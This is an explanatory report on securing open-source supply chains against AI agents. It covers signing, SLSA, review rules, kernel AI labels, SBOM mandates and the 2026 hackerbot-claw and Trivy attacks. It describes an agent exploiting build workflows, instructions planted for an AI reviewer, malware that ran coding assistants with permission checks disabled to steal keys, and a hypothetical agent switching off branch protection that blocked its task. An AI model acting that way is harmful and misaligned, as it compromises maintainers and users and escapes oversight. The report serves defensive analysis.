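Signing makes impersonation harder because a stranger's agent can put the maintainer's name on a commit but can't sign it with the maintainer's key. The platform's login records already give some of this protection, since GitHub logs which account uploaded a commit, whatever names are in it. Signatures add more when code moves between platforms and people can no longer check those records. They add less if an attacker takes over the maintainer's whole account, because the attacker can then register a new key.

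Signatures are also useful after an incident if the agent has its own key. The maintainer can list everything the agent signed and revoke its key without locking out any people. With Copilot, the session logs may also show which issue or comment misled the agent. If the agent used its operator's key, the maintainer has to review all of the operator's work from that period.

GitHub stores a permanent record the first time it verifies a commit, and the commit keeps its "Verified" badge even if the key's owner later revokes the key. A maintainer who discovers that an agent's key was stolen a month ago will still see the badge on every commit the thief signed with it. The record includes the time of verification, so the maintainer can at least find the commits that GitHub verified after the theft.

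### The SLSA Source Track

Signatures don't show whether anyone reviewed a change. SLSA's Source Track, added in version 1.2, covers this by having the hosting platform record how each version of the source came about. Each of its four levels includes the requirements of the levels below it. The last column of the table is about an agent that has permission to merge.

| Level | What SLSA requires | What the agent could still do |
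|---|---|---|
| 1 | The project uses version control | Rewrite the branch's history to hide a change |
| 2 | The platform preserves the history and records who changed what, and when | Merge a change that skips the project's tests |
| 3 | The platform enforces the project's own rules, such as passing tests | Merge a harmful change that passes the tests, without anyone's agreement |
| 4 | Two trusted people agree to every change | Mislead the reviewers, or benefit from their not reading closely |

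The platform publishes a short signed summary for each version. SLSA's example contains the commit's hash, the repository, the branches that pointed to the commit, the result "PASSED" and the level reached. A build service or a user's installer can refuse any source whose summary doesn't show the required level. The summary doesn't name anyone. Identities and reviews belong in more detailed records. SLSA leaves the format of those records to each platform, so a user who depends on hundreds of projects may find them hard to check automatically.

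The rules also have to apply without interruption. In one of SLSA's examples, an administrator turns off branch protection, adds a change and turns protection back on. If the platform tracks its rules properly, the gap resets the branch's record, and the project can claim the protection only from the next version onward. An agent with administrator rights could do the same in seconds, perhaps only because the rule was blocking its task, which is a good reason not to give agents such rights.

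SLSA allows a project to exempt a "trusted robot" from review permanently, and mentions Dependabot, which updates dependencies automatically. Its list of threats nevertheless recommends that two people review even robots' changes, in case an attacker takes over the robot. To count as trusted, a robot must have an "identity and codebase" that no single person can influence. This requirement suits a program that always follows the same code. An agent built on a language model could also meet it, but a stranger can still change what the agent does by writing a comment that it reads. Projects would be wise not to extend the exemption to such agents.

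### Two reviewers and many accounts

Level 4 requires either one trusted person to submit a change and another to approve it, or two trusted people to approve a change from somebody else. A stranger with fifty accounts can't use them to approve a change, because none of them has the right to approve. The attacker would first have to get accounts promoted.

Suppose an attacker uses agents to run one account in each of 1,000 projects, and each account has a 5% chance of eventually gaining the right to approve changes. These numbers are invented. If one trusted person can merge alone, the attacker can expect to control 1,000 × 0.05 = 50 projects. If two must agree, the attacker needs two accounts with approval rights in the same project. Running two accounts in each project, the attacker can expect to control only 1,000 × 0.05² = 2.5.

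That is a twentyfold improvement only if the two promotions are independent, and the first account promoted could recommend the second. The attacker could also try more projects, which takes little effort when agents do the work. An attacker with one trusted account may not need another if a real maintainer will approve a plausible change without reading it carefully. SLSA explicitly doesn't address reviewers who approve blindly, changes that disguise a backdoor as a bug, or two trusted people who collude.

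The rule also gives people a reason to hide their agents. SLSA counts only humans as trusted persons, so a change from an agent's own account needs two human reviewers. If a maintainer's agent submits the same change through the maintainer's account, one other reviewer is enough.

GitHub now lets Copilot's code review approve pull requests as well as comment on them. These approvals can't count towards Level 4 because Copilot is not a person. A project that requires approvals on GitHub should check how GitHub counts Copilot's before relying on the total. If Copilot also wrote the change, its review may well repeat any misunderstanding that caused a bug.

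### The Linux kernel's label for AI use

The simplest way to record AI involvement is to ask contributors to mention it. The Linux kernel has a written rule that grew out of a 2025 maintainers' meeting. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the developer Sasha Levin promised to put the consensus in writing but not to enforce it.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that a patch made with AI help should include the line "Assisted-by: LLM". Kernel patches also need a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies that they have the right to submit the code. This line is ordinary text, not a cryptographic signature. AI agents may not add it, and the person who does takes full responsibility for the patch. The instructions for finding and fixing bugs also forbid an assistant from sending anything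 itself, which rules out autonomous contributors.

In July 2026, the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the AI label in a patch called *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. He objected that many people didn't comply, that naming models gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had explained what the information was for. The kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman (Greg KH, 2026) replied that he reviews a patch differently if he knows a model helped write it. If people lie when he asks, he wrote, "that's on them". Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) also found the labels useful, even if many were missing, and suggested that contributors say how much of a patch the model had written.

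Mauro Carvalho Chehab (2026) did not care which tools people used, so long as the patch was good. He thought that bad AI patches were easy to recognise by their florid descriptions, useless comments and needless rewrites, and that software could probably flag them more reliably than contributors would.

The kernel project kept the label but dropped the model names. When proposing this compromise on the mailing list, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* mentioned that at least one maintainer had been deleting the labels before applying patches. Even an honest disclosure may therefore never reach the public history.

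A dishonest contributor can leave the line out, and so can a developer who changed a setting and forgot about it. The line is still useful for careless contributions, which mostly come from people who don't mean to deceive. A reviewer who sees it knows to check, for instance, that a function the patch calls exists.

### Recognising agents that nobody has declared

Carvalho Chehab's idea of automatic detection works fairly well on existing data. Ghaleb trained a system, AgenTag, on 33,580 pull requests from five agents and 6,618 that AIDev attributes to people. He first removed explicit marks such as co-author lines, tool links and agent names. The system converts each pull request into a list of numbers and learns to place lists from the same agent close together. It assigns a new pull request to the nearest group, or labels it as the work of an unknown agent if no group is close enough.

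The classifier reached an F1 score of 0.89 on balanced data when telling agents from people. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. The score was 0.85 when the classifier used only the title and description. At least 5% of the supposedly human pull requests included a statement from the developer that an agent had helped.

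Using this system as a filter would produce many false accusations. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pull requests come from agents and the rest from people, and that the system correctly identifies 89% of each group. It would correctly flag 178 pull requests from agents and wrongly flag 88 from people, so about a third of its accusations would be false.

It would also be easy to evade. Nearly all of the signal comes from the descriptions and commit messages rather than the code. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, an earlier study by the same researcher (Ghaleb, 2026), told the five agents apart with an F1 of 97.2%, but it identified Codex mainly by the layout of its multi-line commit messages. An operator can rewrite the description or tell the agent to imitate somebody's style. Detection is therefore more likely to catch people who don't try to hide their agents than attackers who do.

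### AI bills of materials and signed approvals

Some developers want a fuller record than one line of text. The TODO Group, a network of offices that manage open source inside companies, describes an AI bill of materials. It would record which model or agent took part, what instructions it followed and how closely people reviewed the result. Nobody has settled what such a record should include.

OpenFab, an experimental open-source project, shows how a system might record how a change was made and who approved it. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with conditions that a program can test. It then writes the code, runs the tests and, if they pass, signs a record of the process. Before the change can be merged, a set number of people from an approved group must also sign, for example two out of five, and nobody can merge their own work. The signatures stay with the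 code if it moves to another platform, where anyone can check them without contacting the original platform.

This is stronger than a label because nobody can alter the record unnoticed once OpenFab has signed it. But an outside contributor can generate code with another tool and open an ordinary pull request, which will have no record, just like one from a person who wrote the code by hand. If the project requires a record for every change, people who write code by hand must also produce one, and a dishonest contributor can still claim to have written everything personally.

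The signed approvals are harder to avoid, because the project can refuse to merge without them. Their value depends on how the project chooses the approvers. If one person controls two of the five identities, that person can approve anything. A signature also doesn't show whether the approver read the code. The TODO Group lists the extra work for developers and maintainers as another open question.

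Signing an agent's identity also has the problem of omission. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a system for agents that work together in a company's computing cluster. Each agent presents a "card" describing itself. The build pipeline signs the card through Sigstore, and a separate check at run time confirms that the card matches the program presenting it. Together, the signature and the check can show where a card came from and whether someone changed it.

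However, the system accepts cards with no Sigstore signature, even in strict mode, to avoid breaking older agents. An attacker could apparently replace a signed card with an unsigned one and still pass this check. Signed agent identities on pull requests would have the same weakness if projects kept accepting contributions without them, which projects must do unless they are willing to require proof of identity from every human contributor.

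### Scoring contributors by reputation

Since an attacker can leave out a label, some researchers prefer evidence from the contributor's past. In *ARMS* (Actor Reputation Metric Systems), Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025) propose a system that would score contributors on their security record and advise maintainers how carefully to review their contributions. The system is a design, and they have not yet tested whether the scores predict attacks.

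The score draws on seven signals. Two concern the contributor's own code: how many vulnerabilities it has introduced and how quickly they were fixed, and the same for vulnerable dependencies. The other five concern the projects a contributor runs, namely whether they use security scanning, code signing, branch protection, a channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and automated checks. Each signal gets a score S between 0 and 1 and a weight α for its importance, and in the simplest version the total is

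R = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + ... + α₇S₇.

ARMS then adjusts the total for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are to other developers.

An agent could build much of this reputation automatically. It can switch on scanning, signing and branch protection in its own repositories within minutes, and keep dependencies up to date more diligently than most people. ARMS gives little weight to projects that hardly anyone uses, so creating a hundred empty repositories would not help much. But it measures use by downloads, stars and forks, and scripts can inflate all three.

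A long history and connections are harder to fake quickly. Kalu and colleagues apply their signals to the attacker behind the XZ Utils backdoor, who joined that project within a year of opening a GitHub account and had almost no public history elsewhere. The account would have scored low at that point, but its two years of useful work on the project would then have raised the score. They concede that no reputation system works against someone who builds trust deliberately, but take comfort in how much effort this requires. It requires much less human effort when agents do the work.

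A reputation is also weak evidence about an agent whose model has changed. Kalu and colleagues recommend tying an agent's score to its exact version. That makes sense for agents with their own accounts, but a developer can switch models or start using an agent without anyone else knowing, and the developer's account keeps its score.

### Vouching, newcomers and pseudonyms

Some maintainers use a simpler method and keep a list of people they trust. A newcomer may discuss problems but can't open a pull request until somebody on the project vouches for them. This has an advantage over a score, which an agent can raise by doing a lot of work. Even if a thousand fake accounts vouch for each other, none can contribute until a person the project already trusts lets one in. If the list also records who vouched for whom, the maintainers can remove a bad account and recheck everyone it vouched for.

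Sharing lists between projects would save newcomers from starting over at each one, but it would also let one careless or deceived maintainer admit an attacker to all of them. A vouch covers only an account. A maintainer who has known the account's owner for years may not know that the owner connected an agent to it last week.

Both methods make contributing harder for honest newcomers. Someone who has spent ten years writing private code for a company may have a recent GitHub account, few public contributions and interest in only one or two projects. The XZ attacker's account looked much the same at the start, and so do the accounts of many students. Honest beginners vastly outnumber attackers, so nearly everyone who fits this description is harmless. Kalu and colleagues therefore want maintainers to treat someone with a thin history as unknown, and to ask for a smaller change or a closer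 review instead of rejecting the person. They also expect some people to contribute less if they know a system is scoring them, and suggest using such a system only for critical projects such as the Linux kernel.

Pseudonymous contributors have more to lose, because they can build a reputation under an invented name but can't bring along their record from a job or an older account without revealing who they are. ARMS would limit what it exposes by asking contributors' consent and showing maintainers only summaries, but consent means less if a project won't review a pull request without a score. With vouching, a pseudonymous contributor has to find someone willing to recommend a person they have never met. A friendly agent with plenty of time could ask many maintainers to vouch for it.

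## What SBOM mandates require and what an ingredient list can reveal

Companies that buy finished software rarely see the signatures and review records for individual changes, but they can ask for the product's software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of its components. From December 2027, the European Union will require companies that sell software or connected devices there to draw one up. SBOMs are very useful for finding known vulnerabilities in third-party packages, but much less useful for detecting a harmful change that an agent has made to a package's own code.

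### What an entry contains

Two formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, are widely used, and programs can read both. The CycloneDX entry below describes pandas, a Python library for analysing data. The component values come from *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (Radanliev, Maple and colleagues, 2026), but the hash is a placeholder, and the dependency on NumPy, another library, was added here.

```json
{
  "components": [{
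    "bom-ref": "pkg:pypi/pandas@1.5.2",
    "type": "library",
    "name": "pandas",
    "version": "1.5.2",
    "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "..." }],
    "licenses": [{ "license": { "id": "BSD-3-Clause" } }],
    "purl": "pkg:pypi/pandas@1.5.2"
  }],
  "dependencies": [{
    "ref": "pkg:pypi/pandas@1.5.2",
    "dependsOn": ["pkg:pypi/numpy@1.23.5"]
  }]
}
```

The purl, or package URL, joins the registry, name and version into one string that a program can look up. The name alone would be ambiguous because another registry may have a different package called pandas. The hash identifies one exact file, and the licence sets the terms of use. The last part records that pandas needs NumPy, which would have its own entry in a full list.

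*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is the main US reference for what an SBOM should contain. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published it in July with partner agencies from 13 other countries. It defines 17 fields, ten of them new since the 2021 version. Eight of the 17 describe each component, and the pandas entry covers all of these except the producer, meaning whoever created the component. The other nine describe the list itself, including who made it, when, with which tool and at what stage of development. An SBOM author who leaves something out should indicate whether it is unknown or withheld.

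### How tools make the list and check it

A tool such as Syft can make the list from the project's lock file (a record of the exact package versions it uses), the folder of installed packages or the finished program. A second tool, such as Grype, then looks up each component in public databases of known vulnerabilities. Each record gives a package name and the affected versions. For instance, if a record covered every version of pandas before 1.5.3, the entry above would match.

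A match shows only that the vulnerable component is present, and the product may never use the faulty part of it. Radanliev and colleagues repeat an estimate that about 95% of the vulnerabilities in listed components can't be exploited in the product. Suppliers can use a separate document, called a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), to state which ones can. Somebody still has to assess each vulnerability, and a mistake could hide a real problem.

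Two tools can give different lists for the same program because they look at different evidence. A tool that reads the source code finds the packages the developers asked for, including some that only the tests use. A tool that inspects the finished program finds what the build included, but may miss a library that the compiler has merged into a larger file. Neither will list a package that the program downloads while it runs. This is why CISA wants each list to state whether its author made it before, during or after the build.

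Radanliev and colleagues scanned the installed Python environment of their own project and found a vulnerability in torch 2.7.1, a machine-learning library. When they scanned an SBOM made from the project's folder, they found no vulnerabilities. They recommend making an SBOM first, because this removed two false warnings, and then investigating torch separately. But a company that had received only the SBOM would have had no warning to investigate.

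One way to measure an SBOM's completeness is to compare it with the components that a program actually loads. If a program loads ten components and the SBOM has nine entries, eight of them correct, the capture rate is 8/10, or 80%. CISA has added a field for signing the list, but signing doesn't raise the capture rate, and the minimum elements don't cover the accuracy of the contents.

### The US rules after January 2026

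In May 2021, President Biden's executive order on cybersecurity told the National Institute of Standards and Technology to issue guidance that included giving buyers an SBOM for each product. Two memoranda from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-22-18 and M-23-16, then required federal agencies to obtain a form from software producers attesting that the producers followed secure development practices. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but didn't have to. Another Biden order, in January 2025, would have required suppliers to send CISA their attestations in machine-readable form with supporting evidence, but President Trump removed that requirement in June 2025.

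OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) withdrew both memoranda on 23 January 2026 for imposing "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, but each now decides what evidence to demand from suppliers. An agency's contract may require a producer to supply a current SBOM on request. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes the change as a move away from a single government-wide approach.

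No general US rule requires software suppliers to provide an SBOM, and Radanliev and colleagues are wrong to write that anyone who wants to work with the federal government must produce one. CISA's minimum elements describe what a good SBOM contains but create no new requirements. Some buyers and regulators do require SBOMs. Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025) advises companies interested in Golden Dome, the planned US missile defence system, that they will need detailed ones. Makers of internet-connected medical devices have had to submit SBOMs to the Food and Drug Administration since 2023.

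### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is binding law in every member state. It covers software and hardware that can connect to a device or network and are supplied as part of a commercial activity. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties begin to apply, manufacturers will have to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format "covering at the very least the top-level dependencies", according to the annex as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu.

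Top-level dependencies are the packages that the manufacturer chose directly. Under CISA's guidance, an SBOM should include their dependencies too, at every level. The Act also doesn't require manufacturers to publish the SBOM. They keep it with the product's technical documentation for at least ten years, and the authorities can request it, but customers may never see it. The European Commission may later specify the format and contents.

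Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are exploiting. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened its reporting platform the same day (cyberresilienceact.eu, 2026). Manufacturers must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notice within 72 hours. An incident is severe if, for example, it could lead to malicious code in the product. A company that discovered that an agent had merged a backdoor into its product would probably have to report it.

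### Who is bound

The Act treats the people along the supply chain very differently.

| Who | Position under the Act | Must draw up an SBOM? |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer, who markets a product under its own name as part of a commercial activity | Full duties, even if the product is free of charge | Yes |
| Open-source steward, an organisation that gives lasting support to open-source software intended for commercial use | Lighter duties | No |
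| Maintainer who makes no money from the project | Not bound | No |
| Contributor to a project that someone else is responsible for | Not bound | No |
| Registry or code-hosting platform | Not bound merely for hosting software | No |

An unpaid maintainer can accept donations without becoming a manufacturer if they don't intend to make a profit. Someone who charges more than the cost of technical support, or uses the software to make money from other services, may count as a manufacturer. The Commission adopted guidance on these questions on 27 July 2026, but Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that it isn't legally binding.

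Only a legal person, such as a foundation or a company, can be a steward, so individual volunteers aren't covered. Stewards must document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper vulnerability handling, as set out in Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*. They must also notify the authorities of exploited vulnerabilities they become aware of and encourage people to share information about vulnerabilities, according to GitHub's *What the EU’s new software legislation means for developers* (2024).

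The authorities can order a steward to correct its failures, as OpenSSF's *OSS Stewards Obligations Checklist* notes, but they can't fine it under the Act, according to the compliance guide Sorena. Manufacturers face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's Obligations for Open Source Software*.

Manufacturers are also responsible for the components they take from people the Act doesn't bind. They have to exercise "due diligence", which can mean checking whether a component has known vulnerabilities, reviewing its update history or running extra security tests. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. The Act doesn't require an unpaid maintainer to accept the fix or supply an SBOM, although companies may well ask for one.

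The same rules apply when an agent writes the code. A company that sells the result is still its manufacturer. A person whose agent sends pull requests to strangers' projects is presumably a contributor and so falls outside the Act. The law therefore puts pressure on the companies that sell software, although most outside contributions from agents enter the supply chain earlier, through upstream projects.

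### A backdoor in the project's own code

An SBOM for a system with the XZ Utils backdoor would have listed XZ Utils 5.6.1, with the right hash and licence. A scan would have missed the backdoor because nobody had reported it yet. Most of the hidden code was in test files, and CISA allows an SBOM to leave out files that aren't code. A careless fix to the date library would be just as hard to spot, because the SBOM would show only a new version number, as it does after every release.

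After Andres Freund reported the backdoor, a company with good SBOMs could have searched them for the two bad versions and known within minutes which systems to fix. But the SBOMs would have needed to include indirect dependencies. On the affected systems, the SSH server used a library from systemd, the program that starts and manages Linux services, and that library used XZ. A list of only the server's direct dependencies would have left out XZ.

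The backdoored versions had been available for about five weeks by then. If a company had installed the first one immediately and needed five days (an invented figure) to search its machines by hand, good SBOMs would have cut its exposure from 39 days to 34. This reduction matters less for a deliberate backdoor, which the attacker knows about from the first day, than for an honest mistake. Attackers may not know about a mistake until it is announced, and then anyone can look for systems that still have it.

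### A dependency that the agent did not need

Suppose an agent fixing the date library's handling of 29 February installs a calendar package, which brings in twelve others. The library's next SBOM will have 13 new entries. A build pipeline can compare each SBOM with the previous one and stop if a new component isn't on a list of approved packages. Someone can then ask why a one-line fix needs 13 packages, and remove them before the release. An SBOM can prevent harm here if the pipeline makes the comparison and a person investigates the result.

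The maintainer could have found the same packages in the pull request's changes to the lock file. The comparison is more useful to a company that uses the library and never sees its pull requests. No SBOM field records why a component is there, so a person has to judge whether it's necessary. The check also comes too late if a developer has already installed the packages and one of them ran malicious code during installation.

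An agent can also copy code from another project instead of installing it. CISA regards copied code as effectively a dependency and suggests listing it as one, since otherwise a vulnerability in the original won't match anything in the SBOM. But an agent may reproduce a function from a public project without mentioning its source, and a maintainer who merges it would then have no reason to list it.

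### An invented or impostor package

If the agent invents a package name and installs the malicious package that an attacker has registered under it (slopsquatting), the SBOM correctly lists that package's name, version, purl and hash. Because the package is new and nobody has reported it, a vulnerability scan finds nothing, just as it would for a safe package. A malicious package whose name differs from a popular package's by one letter would also pass.

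The producer field offers little protection, since an attacker can put any name in the package's own description and a tool may copy it. CISA wants SBOM authors to mark the producer as unknown when it isn't clear who produced the package, which could warn users. But none of CISA's 17 fields records how old a package is or how many people use it. A list of approved packages would catch the impostor, and an SBOM lets a company check hundreds of components against that list at once. It would be even safer to check packages before the agent installs them.

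After someone exposes the impostor, a search of SBOMs can find the products that contain it. But a package that steals a password during installation and then deletes itself may not appear in an SBOM made after the build. The company would still have to find out which machines installed the package and replace any passwords it could have taken.

### Extending SBOMs to AI

The term "AI bill of materials" has several meanings. The TODO Group uses it for a record of how an agent made a change. In May 2026, CISA and its G7 partners published separate guidance on SBOMs for AI systems. That guidance covers products that contain AI, whose buyers might want information about the model or its data. A company could use it to document a chatbot, but it wouldn't cover a date library the chatbot had helped write.

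Radanliev and colleagues use the term for lists that software agents make and keep up to date. Their three agents follow fixed rules and aren't language models. The first agent records the installed components before a job starts and, if it estimates that the list is less than 95% complete, tries loading further components in isolation. The second watches which libraries the job loads as it runs. The third uses this evidence to give each known vulnerability a status, such as "not affected" or "requires review". The system also computes one hash over the list, the script, the settings and the output, so a reviewer can detect later changes to any of them.

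They tested the system in secure computing environments for sensitive research data. The jobs anonymised data, processed it and trained models. They then repeated the jobs and compared the results with those of three existing tools for making research repeatable.

| System | Identical output | Equivalent output | Same software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic AIBOM | 96.4% | 98.6% | 100% |
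| ReproZip | 72.1% | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| SciUnit | 68.5% | 91.2% | 71.4% |
| ProvStore | 22.6% | 57.8% | 18.3% |

The system used about 4% of the processor's capacity and less than 300 MB of memory. Removing the first agent raised the rate of missed components by 14%, and removing the second caused the system to miss libraries that loaded late.

These results are good evidence that watching a program run gives a fuller list than inspecting it once beforehand, but weak evidence about security, because the table measures repeatability and none of the three rival tools makes SBOMs. The system also gave every vulnerability the same status when it repeated a job, but it would score 100% even if it repeated the same wrong answer. It could still help with agents that download packages while they work, since its second agent could detect the new libraries. It would not stop them based on a vulnerability's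 status, because Radanliev and colleagues leave automatic blocking to future work.

### Whether the rules ask for AI authorship

Neither the US rules nor the Cyber Resilience Act's SBOM duty requires anyone to record that AI wrote a piece of code. The European Union defines an SBOM as a record of components and the relationships between them. CISA's SBOM fields include one producer for each component, but not the people or agents who wrote its code. If an agent compiled the SBOM, it could appear in the tool field, but CISA wants the author field to name whoever operated the agent.

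The Commission could try to add AI authorship when it specifies the contents of SBOMs. Manufacturers would have to report it, but they would depend on labels from maintainers and contributors whom the Act doesn't cover and who could easily leave them out. A yes or no for each component would also become less useful as agents write more code. Most large packages would soon contain some AI-written code, and a buyer couldn't tell from the answer whether anyone had checked it.

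## Reported attacks on build pipelines: hackerbot-claw and TanStack

Commit signatures, review records and SBOMs mostly describe code that a project has accepted. In several attacks in 2026, harmful code ran on the project's build machines seconds or minutes after arriving in a pull request that nobody had accepted. In one case, this led to malicious packages with valid provenance.

### A stranger's code with the project's privileges

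Projects often test a pull request before anyone reads it, so their pipelines run code from strangers. GitHub's ordinary trigger for this, `pull_request`, is fairly safe. When the code comes from an outsider's fork, the job gets no secrets and can't change the project, and a maintainer usually has to approve a newcomer's first run.

Some jobs need more access, for example to add a label or post a comment. For these, GitHub offers `pull_request_target`, which starts without approval and gives the job the project's access token, secrets and cache. This is reasonable if the job never runs anything from the pull request. But if the job downloads the pull request's code and builds or tests it, that code can do whatever the job can do. GitHub (2026) calls this a "pwn request" and blames it for multiple supply-chain incidents.

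Two related mistakes have much the same effect. One is to insert text that the stranger chose, such as a branch name, into a command that a job runs, so the machine executes part of that text. The other is to let any user start a privileged job by writing a comment. In all these cases, even a maintainer who reads the change carefully and rejects it is too late.

In June 2026, GitHub released a new version of the standard step that downloads code into a job. In a `pull_request_target` job, it won't fetch a pull request from an outsider's fork unless the project sets an option with "unsafe" in its name. GitHub planned to extend this to older versions in July, but only for workflows that follow a major version such as v4. Workflows pinned to an exact version or commit, which is otherwise safer, have to be upgraded. The change also doesn't cover jobs triggered by comments, or jobs that download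 the code with a different command.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

The GitHub account hackerbot-claw appeared on 20 February 2026. Its profile described an "autonomous security research agent" running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The profile also included a request for cryptocurrency donations and, according to SC Media, a claim to have scanned 47,391 repositories for weak workflows.

The monitoring company Datadog was among hackerbot-claw's targets. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, reports 16 pull requests, two issues and eight comments from the account across nine repositories between 27 February and 2 March. The fullest description of the attacks is *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), published by StepSecurity, which sells protection for build pipelines. The table combines both sources.

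| Target | Way in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| awesome-go, a list of software for the Go language | Code in a script that checked pull requests | Code ran and stole an access token |
| Trivy, a vulnerability scanner | Code in a setup step | Takeover of the repository |
| Akri, a cloud-computing project | Code in a version script, started by a comment | Code ran |
| Datadog's infrastructure scanner | Commands hidden in a filename | Code ran and added a harmless commit |
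| Microsoft's AI discovery agent | Commands hidden in a branch name | Code probably ran |
| RustPython, a version of Python | Commands hidden in a branch name | Started, then failed on an encoding error |
| ambient-code's platform | Instructions planted for an AI reviewer | The reviewer did not follow them |

Counts of the breached projects range from three to six. The closing list in Sharma's article confirms that code ran at awesome-go and Akri and describes a full compromise of Trivy, but the article gives totals of four, five and six elsewhere. Datadog's logs confirm that its scanner was also breached, which brings the count to four. The higher totals depend on including Microsoft, where the evidence is a long pause in the logs and a corrupted file, and RustPython, where the attack only partly worked.

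Datadog had little time to react, according to its timeline. The first pull request arrived at 5:26:25 UTC, and the company's AI system for screening changes raised an alert 33 seconds later. By then, the pipeline had already tried and failed to run the hidden command. The attacker's second pull request came 18 minutes later, and its command ran within 15 seconds.

The attacker could then add a branch to the repository but could not change the main branch. Datadog requires signed commits, but Hamsen and colleagues credit other measures for limiting the damage. The company's rules require a pull request for any change to the main branch, restrict who can change version tags, and stop automated jobs from approving pull requests. The job also had no access to critical secrets.

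### The Trivy takeover

Many companies run Aqua Security's Trivy in their pipelines to look for known vulnerabilities. Its repository had contained a vulnerable workflow since October 2025. *Hackerbot-Claw* (Cohen, 2026) explains that one of the workflow's steps came from the downloaded copy of the pull request's code, so an attacker could replace that step. A comment in the file incorrectly stated that the workflow never executed code from the pull request. The job also held a token that worked across Aqua's open-source organisation, which was far more access than it needed.

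The attacker used the token to delete Trivy's releases, make the repository private and replace it with an empty one. Cohen counts 97 deleted releases, whereas InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* gives 178. The attacker also published two malicious versions of Trivy's extension for the VS Code editor. Both versions searched the developer's machine for five AI coding assistants, started them with their permission checks turned off and told them to collect passwords and keys. The second version was supposed to upload what it collected to a repository under the victim's account, but Cohen found no such public repository.

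Cohen places the token theft and the destruction within a 45-minute period on 28 February. The maintainers' audit logs are better evidence and show a slower attack. According to the timeline in Robert's *Trivy wiped out after a supply chain attack by an AI bot*, an account other than hackerbot-claw opened a suspicious pull request just after midnight on 27 February, and someone was using the stolen token by noon. hackerbot-claw opened its pull request 15 hours after that, and the mass deletion followed on 1 March.

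Aqua replaced its credentials that day but missed some. On 19 March, attackers used the remaining access to publish a malicious Trivy 0.69.4. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) reports that they also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub pipelines. The malicious code stole secrets and then ran the usual scan, so users saw the output they expected.

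Microsoft (2026) attributes the March attack to TeamPCP, a criminal group whose name also appears in the malware. Aqua treats the February and March incidents as stages of one attack. That connection doesn't prove that TeamPCP ran hackerbot-claw, since criminals can sell or share stolen credentials.

### Whether a person steered the agent

Sharma and Robert both describe hackerbot-claw as an autonomous bot, but its speed doesn't prove that it was. In one case, it uploaded its first change 11 seconds after copying the repository, which an ordinary script can do if the change is prepared in advance. At awesome-go, the attacker sent a version that stole the access token 11 minutes after confirming that its code ran, which a person could do with an AI model's help.

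Cohen found several signs that a person was involved. Someone had manually started 10 of the 69 automated runs in the account's profile repository, in four sessions that appear to fall within working hours. Shortly after the Trivy attack, the account also cut its public status updates from every 30 minutes to every five hours, apparently to attract less attention.

The earlier account's activity also weakens the claim that hackerbot-claw acted autonomously. BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* reports that the account tried a similar attack on a test repository at the software company New Relic a month before. It then opened the first suspicious pull request at Trivy, about five hours before hackerbot-claw's campaign began. Trivy's lead maintainer believes that the same attacker controlled both accounts.

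Cohen concludes that this was "a human operator using an LLM as an execution layer". That is probably right, although the same article says it is highly likely that the agent operated autonomously. Both can be true if a person chose the targets and methods and left the agent to write and submit the pull requests. hackerbot-claw would then still be an autonomous AI contributor for a maintainer's purposes, because nobody approved each step. The claim that it runs on Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the attacker's own profile.

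### What the controls would have changed at Trivy

Build provenance would have made little difference to the February attack, in which the attacker deleted real releases. It might have stopped the editor extension if the marketplace had required a record from Aqua's pipeline. In March, the attackers started Trivy's real release automation, so a provenance record would have listed the correct pipeline, and a user would have had to notice that the source commit was wrong.

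In February, independent rebuilders would have helped instead by preserving copies of Trivy after the attacker deleted the releases from GitHub. Tools that downloaded Trivy from GitHub stopped working, and Robert points out that only sources such as Linux package repositories could still supply it. The attacker also deleted the original checksums, so nobody can now independently verify the old releases. Hashes that a rebuilder had published elsewhere would have made verification possible.

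The deleted files included SBOMs, so users have good reason to keep their own copies. In March, an SBOM could have helped a company find Trivy 0.69.4 if one of its products included the scanner. It normally wouldn't have helped the company find trivy-action, because a product's SBOM doesn't list every tool its pipeline runs.

In March, the attackers copied the author names, dates and messages of the original commits, but their copies lacked the GitHub signatures that the originals had. Pipelines that followed a version tag didn't check for signatures. Pipelines that named an exact commit were mostly safe, but Docker warns that some older commits of trivy-action still fetched a malicious companion component.

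Safer workflow settings would have made the biggest difference. Aqua could have removed the vulnerable workflow, as it did afterwards, or given the job a token that could only read one repository. BoostSecurity's scanner flagged the problem on 29 November 2025, and the company says the scanner's free version would also have found it.

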